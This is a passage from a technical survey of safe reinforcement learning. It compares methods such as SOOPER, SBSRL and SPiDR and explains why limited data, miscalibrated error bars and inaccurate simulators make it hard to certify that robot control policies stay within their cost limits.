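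For example, suppose a direct route earns 10 before it triggers the switch, and the fallback policy would then earn another 30. Another route earns 50 without triggering it. The learner compares 40 with 50 and takes the second route. Because SOOPER uses an estimate of the reward the agent will actually get, it doesn't need the artificial penalty, possibly in the millions, that MASE needs to discourage its emergency stops. When Wendl and colleagues let simulated episodes continue past the switch, nothing discouraged the learner from triggering it, and the learner's costs stayed high on the cart and race-car tasks.

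Each simulated step also receives a bonus proportional to the model's uncertainty. Suppose a familiar route has a value of 50, and an unfamiliar one has an estimated value of 45 with a total uncertainty of 2. With a bonus weight of 3, the unfamiliar route scores 51 and the agent tries it. If the new data confirm the estimate of 45 and reduce the uncertainty to 0.5, the score falls to 46.5 and the agent returns to the familiar route.

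Even a poor route may provide useful data. Lower uncertainty also lowers the pessimistic cost estimates, so actions that used to trigger the switch to the fallback policy may start to pass the check. A learner that only followed reward might never collect these data. The bonus weight still has to be tuned. In the cart task, regret was lowest at an intermediate value, because the learner explored too little with a small bonus and wasted episodes with a large one.

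Wendl and colleagues prove that the total regret over N episodes is at most of order

I^(7/2) × √N

where I, the information gain, measures how much the data could teach the model. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero only if I grows more slowly than N^(1/7). For very smooth dynamics, I grows roughly like a power of log N, which is slow enough. For rougher dynamics it can grow like N^0.2, and the bound then grows faster than N and says nothing.

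Even in a favourable case, the bound falls slowly. If I equals the natural logarithm of N, the average loss per episode is at most about 27 after a thousand episodes and about 10 after a million, ignoring constant factors, which can be very large. The proof requires the fallback policy to act with some randomness, so that its data cover every action the best policy might take. With two controls that range from −1 to 1 and random noise of 0.5 in each, this requirement alone contributes a factor of about nine million.

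The fallback policy also limits what SOOPER can learn. The proof assumes that in every state the fallback policy has no higher expected cost than the best policy. If a skilled driver could take a bend at speed but the fallback policy would crash there, SOOPER prevents the car from entering the bend that fast. In such cases, it converges to the best policy among those from which the fallback policy can always recover.

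### SOOPER's experiments

Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies in simulators with altered physics, such as a longer pole or weaker motors, then continued training in the correct simulator. The five tasks included walking robots, a Safety Gym navigation task and a simulated race car. They compared SOOPER with three alternatives that started from the same policies. SAILR, from 2021, also hands over to a backup policy, while CRPO and a primal-dual learner solve the constrained problem but don't guarantee safety during training.

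SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks. In each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limit. The measured cost is an undiscounted average over 128 episodes, so it tests the expected-cost constraint and could hide individual episodes with high costs.

A good fallback policy helps with learning as well as safety. In one test, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal in a navigation task. A hand-written fallback policy that only braked kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly than with a fallback policy that could already reach the larger goal. Learners that used either fallback policy but started their own policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes.

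The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch added much less cost than a crash. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. Over five random seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the fallback policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. The car also improved safely when its fallback policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving.

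### Checking a sample of models

ActSafe, a 2025 algorithm by Yarden As and colleagues, first runs safe policies chosen only for the information they provide about the environment, and then switches to maximising reward. Vignola and colleagues point out that this can sacrifice reward early in training. They also object that ActSafe's theory needs the worst plausible model, while its implementation finds that model only approximately.

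Their own algorithm, sampling-based safe reinforcement learning (SBSRL), draws a finite number of complete models at random. Before each episode it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets two conditions:

- In every sampled model, its expected cost is below the limit by a fixed margin.
- The total uncertainty along its predicted path is at least a chosen amount.

The condition on uncertainty replaces SOOPER's bonus. If the most rewarding safe policy is already informative enough, the agent follows it. Otherwise it has to take a less familiar path. When no safe policy is informative enough, exploration is complete. SBSRL also applies the limit to the whole policy in advance, averaging over lucky and unlucky outcomes, so it avoids the problem in SOOPER's proof.

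If one of the sampled models is close enough to the truth everywhere, a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in reality. Vignola and colleagues prove that drawing enough samples makes it likely that one is this close, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Suppose a random function has a 13.5 percent chance of staying close enough to the prior estimate everywhere, and the kernel norm of the remaining error is at most 1. For 99 percent confidence, a system with four state variables then needs about 100,000 sampled models, and one with seven needs about 180 million.

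Keeping the margin below 1 also requires an extremely accurate sampled model. For episodes of 100 steps, four state variables, noise of 0.1 and costs of at most 1, the model must predict each state variable to within 0.000005. Random functions come that close much less often than 13.5 percent of the time, so the number of samples actually needed would be far higher. The experiments used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks. Vignola and colleagues describe their sample size as a conservative worst case and say that the theorems do not apply to the neural-network version.

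SBSRL is also only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy it can reach from its starting policies through a gradual series of safe changes. For example, a legged robot that is stable when walking and when running, but falls at every speed in between, might never learn to run.

In simulated pendulum and cart tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limit in every episode and ended with close to the best return. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes before pursuing reward. On the same kind of race car that SOOPER used, SBSRL improved on its starting policy over 75 episodes and three seeds without exceeding the limit, while the version that used only an average prediction had higher constraint costs.

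| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it allows for model error | approximate worst case | uncertainty penalty and a switch to the fallback policy | the same limit in every sampled model |
| How it collects information | explores first, ignoring reward | bonus added to the reward | minimum uncertainty per episode |
| What its theory says about reward | final policy is near-optimal | total regret is bounded | final policy is near-optimal |
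| What it limits | expected cost | expected cost | expected cost |

### Policy gradients as the planner

All of these methods need a planner, which finds a good policy for the current model. In a finite world, the agent can calculate the value of every state. For continuous control, SOOPER and the neural-network version of SBSRL use actor-critic learning, a form of policy-gradient learning with two kinds of network. The critic estimates future reward or cost, and the actor is the policy. In SOOPER, planning goes as follows:

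1. Several neural networks learn to predict the next state from all the real data so far. The spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty σ.
2. The current policy runs in simulation, starting from the average prediction, and collects rewards, bonuses and final payments for switching.
3. The critic learns from these simulated steps, and the actor's parameters move in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.
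4. After a fixed number of updates, the agent runs the new policy for one real episode, with the switch in place, and adds the data to its store.

Most of the unsafe behaviour that a policy-gradient learner needs to estimate costs therefore happens in simulation. Ending simulated episodes at the switch also simplifies the actor's problem, which becomes unconstrained and needs no multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues kept the switch but used CRPO to handle the cost limit in simulation, the agent remained safe but learned more slowly and collected less reward.

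SBSRL uses multipliers, together with an extra penalty for breaking the limit. Its critic estimates a separate cost for each of the five networks, and the actor has to keep all five within the limit. A multiplier that reacts too late does less harm in simulation than on a real machine, because the learner can correct it before the next real episode. But SBSRL has no check during the episode, so if the updates stop before the policy satisfies the constraint, the agent runs an unsafe policy. SBSRL's safety theorem assumes the planner solves its problem exactly. SOOPER relies less on its planner, because a poorly trained actor triggers the fallback policy more often and mainly loses reward.

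## What limited data can and cannot certify

Even a planner that solves its problem exactly has only a limited number of episodes, collected on one machine or in one simulator. The resulting statistical limits affect every method in this field, some more than others.

### Estimating an average cost

Suppose an engineer wants to know a policy's cost return to within 1, with 95 percent confidence. Ni and Kamgarpour use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average from nothing but the range of values a single episode can produce. In their setting, the error after n episodes is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

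√(2 ln(2/δ)) / ((1 − γ)√n).

For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, reducing this to 1 takes about 74,000 episodes. Each iterate is a new policy with a new cost, so the learner needs that many episodes for each iterate.

The episodes also have to be long. Stopping after H steps omits a discounted cost of up to γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 37 at 100 steps and falls to 0.1 only at about 690. At that length, 74,000 episodes take 51 million steps, five times as many as the Point robot's whole training run in Safety Gym. A real robot that takes 50 steps per second would need nearly 12 days to collect the data for one iterate.

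This figure is very pessimistic, partly because Ni and Kamgarpour allow values from −1 to 1 at each step. For safety costs from 0 to 1, the same inequality gives about 18,400 episodes. The inequality must also hold for the worst possible distribution, in which half the episodes are unsafe at every step and the other half never are, giving a standard deviation of 50. If a policy's actual standard deviation is 10, the usual normal approximation gives (1.96 × 10)², or about 384 episodes. However, the engineer has to estimate the standard deviation from the same data, and the estimate will be too low if the batch misses the episodes with the highest safety costs.

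Most researchers average the costs from one batch and treat the result as exact. A batch of 50,000 steps, the smaller size in the original CPO experiments, holds 50 episodes of 1,000 steps. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 10, the 95 percent margin of error on their average is about 2.8. A policy with a true cost of 22 would appear to meet a limit of 20 about one time in 13. Off-policy learners reduce the noise by reusing old episodes, at the risk of bias.

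This error affects barrier methods most, because they divide by the estimated slack. Multiplier methods are less affected because errors in successive batches partly cancel, although the policy may be unsafe in the meantime. One remedy with some experimental support is to add a safety margin, as Achiam and colleagues did by inflating CPO's step costs.

### Violations too rare to appear in a batch

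If 1 percent of a policy's episodes contain a violation, a batch of 50 contains none with probability 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. If safe episodes have zero cost, such a batch gives the learner no sign of the violations, as with the rover that never touched the sand in its ten episodes.

Suppose each violation costs 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.005, half the policy's true expected cost. The estimated cost is 0 in 60 percent of batches and at least 0.02, four times the limit, in the rest. A multiplier partly compensates for this because it falls slightly after a batch without violations and rises by more after a batch with one, so it moves in the right direction on average. CPO and PCPO use only the current batch, so the constraint has no effect on 60 percent of their updates.

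Episodes without violations put an upper limit on the violation rate. If the true rate is q, the chance of n such episodes in a row is (1 − q)^n. An engineer can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate that makes this chance less than 5 percent.

| Clean episodes | Highest violation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

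Showing that a policy violates the constraint in fewer than 0.1 percent of episodes takes about 3,000 episodes with no violations, or about 4,700 with one. Even a good policy will often fail such a test. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 episodes without a violation.

These counts also hold only if the policy stays the same. If 60 iterates run 50 clean episodes each, the 3,000 episodes bound only the average violation rate across the iterates. One iterate could still have a rate of nearly 6 percent.

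The GSE problem requires a failure rate of zero, which no number of episodes can show. MASE had no violations in 100 random grid worlds, which rules out a failure rate above 3 percent in worlds generated the same way. Any stronger claim about MASE has to come from its theorem and the assumptions behind it.

One remedy is a cost that rises before anything goes wrong, for example as a robot nears a hazard, so that safe episodes also carry information. Canary uses this information and exceeded its limit less often than CPO did in all three test tasks.

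MASE and SafeMDP can avoid the problem because they predict unsafe costs from safe measurements, without requiring a violation. Their safety depends instead on the error bars around these predictions.

### The price of strict feasibility

The amount of data needed also depends on whether the final policy may exceed the limit slightly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* compares two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's return may fall short of the best by ε and its cost may exceed the limit by ε. Under strict feasibility, the return may still fall short by ε but the cost must not exceed the limit at all. For S states and A actions, the numbers of samples needed are of order

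relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

up to logarithmic factors. Here ζ is the gap between the limit and the cost of the safest policy. With 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = ζ = 1, these come to 400,000 and 40 million. The relaxed figure is the same as for learning without any constraint.

Strict feasibility takes 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as many samples as relaxed feasibility. Since the cost return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), the quantity (1 − γ)ζ is the safety margin ζ as a fraction of that maximum. A margin of 10 percent requires 100 times as many samples, and a margin of 1 percent requires 10,000 times as many.

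A small error in the estimated cost can lead to a large loss of return. Suppose the limit is 20. The safest policy costs 19 and returns 0, while the best costs exactly 20 and returns 100. If the learner estimates the best policy's cost as 20.01, it has to use the safest policy in about 1 percent of episodes to keep the estimated average cost within the limit. An error of 0.01 in cost therefore reduces the return by about 1. If the safest policy cost 10 instead of 19, the same error would reduce the return by only about 0.1.

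The paper also proves a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this sample requirement in the worst case. Its algorithm needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) removes the need for a simulator. Its agent learns by acting in episodes of H steps, and it needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

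This makes the theory more realistic, but it does not make the learning itself safe. The algorithm subtracts an uncertainty bonus from each estimated cost, so it treats unfamiliar actions as safer than the data suggest, whereas MASE treats them as less safe. Liu and colleagues' measure of violations during learning also allows episodes below the limit to offset episodes above it. They tighten the limit enough to allow for the underestimated costs, so that the final policy is feasible.

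*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on the margin in tasks with no final step, where the number of samples grows as 1/(ε²ζ²). *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) extends the limit-tightening approach to problems with several constraints.

In the extreme case of a zero cost limit, no policy can have a cost below the limit, so ζ is zero and the strict bound is infinite. This suggests that zero is a poor limit for methods that estimate expected cost. It doesn't prove that the GUARD benchmark's tasks, which had a limit of zero, were impossible, because the bound concerns worst cases in finite problems.

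An engineer can avoid needing the extra data by aiming for a stricter limit than the real one, as Dalal and colleagues did with their safety layer. A learner that aims for 19 and exceeds its target by at most 1 stays within the real limit of 20. But its return is close to the best only among policies with a cost of at most 19. In the example, the best such policy has a return of 0 if the safest policy has a cost of 19, and 90 if the safest policy has a cost of 10.

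### Error bars that are too narrow

The safety of MASE, SafeMDP and SNO-MDP depends on how accurate their error bars are. For a Gaussian process, the error bar is the standard deviation multiplied by a factor that depends on the kernel norm, which users rarely know.

Fiedler and colleagues found that researchers typically used a fixed factor of 2, 3 or 4 instead. SafeMDP's implementation used 2. To test how this affects safety, Fiedler and colleagues used SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying one setting at a time while avoiding unsafe ones. They ran it 10,000 times on one artificial function, each time from a random safe starting point.

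| How the error bar was calculated | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed factor of 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, kernel norm set too low | 1,338 |
| Valid formula, true kernel norm | 0 |

Both experiments with the valid formula used a failure probability of 1 percent, which allows about 100 unsafe runs. With the kernel norm set to 2.5, a quarter of its true value, 13 times as many runs were unsafe. These exact rates apply only to this function. In a separate test on 100 functions, error bars with a factor of 2 missed the true function somewhere in 27 percent of data sets on average, but the rate varied widely between functions.

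One part of the problem, the use of fixed factors, is easy to fix. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, researchers probably resorted to them because the older formulas gave very wide error bars or were hard to evaluate. A newer formula calculates the factor from the measurements and gives error bars only slightly wider than those from the common heuristics, but it still needs the kernel norm.

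Fiedler and colleagues' algorithm, LoSBO, does not use the norm. It certifies settings using a Lipschitz constant and a noise bound. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which certified setting to try next, so a poor error bar can waste trials but cannot cause a violation. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will find the best setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it would fail to explore properly in some unusual cases.

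Researchers disagree about how much easier it is to know a Lipschitz constant. Tokmak and colleagues consider it similarly difficult to estimate. Murali and colleagues, whose algorithm also needs one, think it can be more intuitive to estimate from data. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating it from data when every trial must be safe, because the agent would need to collect the data before it knew which trials were safe. They recommend deriving it from physics or a detailed simulator. In the SafeOpt experiment, they calculated it from the true function, which no real user could do.

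### Disagreement between neural networks

For larger systems, researchers usually replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks and use the networks' disagreement as the standard deviation. The proofs require the error bars to be calibrated, meaning that they contain the true value as often as their confidence level states. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) calls this assumption crucial for exploration and notes that users can recalibrate a network's single-step predictions. *UNIQ* (2026) describes ensembles as well calibrated but adds that the scale of their disagreement depends on the task, so it rescales the disagreement.

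*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, or two seconds of movement, the networks generally disagreed more when their predictions were worse, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between disagreement and actual error. But the disagreement was far too small. An error bar of one standard deviation should contain the truth 68 percent of the time, and here it did so 16 percent of the time after one step and 4.6 percent over 100 steps.

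Two features of the design contributed to this. The five networks share most of their parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes. When the model predicts several steps ahead, every network also receives the ensemble's average prediction as its next input, which prevents their forecasts from diverging. Singh tried changing both. The table gives the share of outcomes within one standard deviation over 100 steps.

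| Ensemble | Input for the next step | Recorded trajectories | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, five networks | average prediction | 20 | 4.6% |
| Published, five networks | each network's own prediction | 20 | 33% |
| Rebuilt, five networks with shared parameters | own prediction | 20 | 42% |
| Rebuilt, three independent networks | own prediction | 20 | 48% |
| Rebuilt, five independent networks | own prediction | 4 | 60% |

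Multiplying the published ensemble's standard deviation by a factor chosen for each forecast length brought the coverage of one-standard-deviation error bars to within ten percentage points of the expected 68 percent. Over 100 steps, error bars of two standard deviations still contained only 84 percent of outcomes instead of 95 percent, because large errors, which matter most for safety, were more common than in a normal distribution. On episodes the rebuilt models had not seen, rescaling worked on average but often failed for individual episodes. All the data came from one robot with one gait. Singh trained no policy, so the effect of rescaling on safety remains unmeasured.

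The results suggest different weaknesses in SOOPER and SBSRL. SOOPER multiplies the disagreement at each step by an adjustable weight, so a larger weight could make up for error bars that are too narrow by a constant factor, but not for errors that are much larger in some places than in others. SBSRL already lets each network predict from its own forecasts, but it depends on at least one network being pessimistic enough.

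With few networks, the real cost may exceed the limit even when every prediction meets it, and this is true even in ideal conditions. If reality and five models were all random draws from the same distribution, the real cost of a given policy would exceed all five predictions with probability 1/6. Requiring all five predictions to meet the limit could therefore fail one time in six, and reducing this to 1 percent would take 99 models. Choosing the policy to suit the sampled models makes failure more likely, while the safety margin that Vignola and colleagues build into the limit makes it less likely.

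*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) also warns that good overall calibration does not guarantee good calibration in rare, safety-critical situations. Suppose a rover spends 96 percent of its time on firm ground, where its error bars are right 99 percent of the time, and 4 percent on sand, where they are always wrong. The error bars have about 95 percent coverage overall but give the rover no protection on sand. The paper recommends comparing the model's uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar situations with its uncertainty just before a violation.

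### Training in an inaccurate simulator

Simulated episodes are easy to generate, so a designer can run enough of them to make the sampling error as small as desired, but running more does not correct errors in the simulator. This limit applies to any method that relies on a simulator or a fixed model, including shields, ATACOM and the fallback policies that Wendl and colleagues trained in simulators.

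One response is to require the policy to be safe in every environment within a specified range. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, adapt trust regions and projections to this problem. Each update of their algorithm, RCPO, works as follows:

1. Find the environment in the range that gives the current policy the lowest return.
2. Take a trust-region step that improves the return in that environment.
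3. Find the environment that is worst for safety, and project the policy so that it meets the constraint there.

The environment that is worst for reward can differ from the one that is worst for the constraint. For a delivery robot, a sticky floor may be worst for speed and a slippery one worst for collisions. Both environments can also change as the policy changes, so the algorithm has to keep searching for them. Sun and colleagues bound how far each iterate can violate the constraint in the worst environment. Lagrange multipliers are less reliable here because a worst-case constraint can leave a duality gap. RCPO's guarantee holds only if the range of environments considered includes the real one, and a wider range makes the policy more cautious.

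Domain randomisation is more common in robotics. The designer randomly varies properties such as friction and mass and trains one policy on all the resulting simulators. With a safety constraint, the simplest version limits the average cost across the simulators. If the policy's costs on three simulated floors are 5, 10 and 33, the average is 16, which meets a limit of 20. But if the real floor is like the third, the robot exceeds the limit by 13.

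As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, calculate how large this gap can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average prediction error

The prediction error is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state, and L bounds how quickly the policy's future cost can change between states. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, an average error of 0.01 per step can add about 1 to the real cost. An error of 0.2 can add almost 20, as much as the cost limit in the example.

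The real prediction error is unknown before deployment, so SPiDR estimates it from the disagreement between simulators. At each training step, it runs the same action in several simulators and adds a penalty proportional to the variance of the resulting states to the safety cost. The policy then avoids movements whose outcome depends heavily on the uncertain physics. On a simulated four-legged robot, the disagreement rose sharply when the robot stumbled or flipped over.

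Of the remedies for simulator error, SPiDR has the most direct experimental support. On two kinds of real robot, it met its safety limits without any training on the hardware and performed at least as well as ordinary domain randomisation. However, if every simulator omits the same thing, such as a cable that drags behind the robot, their predictions agree and the penalty is zero despite the error. The safety theorem excludes this case only by assuming that the penalty exceeds the real error.

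A few real episodes can expose some of these shared mistakes. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes a check that uses ten runs of a cautious default policy on a real four-legged robot. Several networks estimate the value of the situations the robot encountered, and if their estimates disagree too much, the check blocks the new policy. It initially rejected a policy trained with up to 1 kg of added or removed mass, although the policy walked stably in simulation. After the researchers widened the range of masses and updated the threshold, the policy passed and was tested in 60-second trials on concrete, carpet and a coated floor.

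The check detects unfamiliar situations, which may take only a few runs, but it doesn't measure how often the new policy fails. The ten runs come from the default policy, and even ten clean runs of the new policy would be consistent with a violation rate as high as 26 percent.
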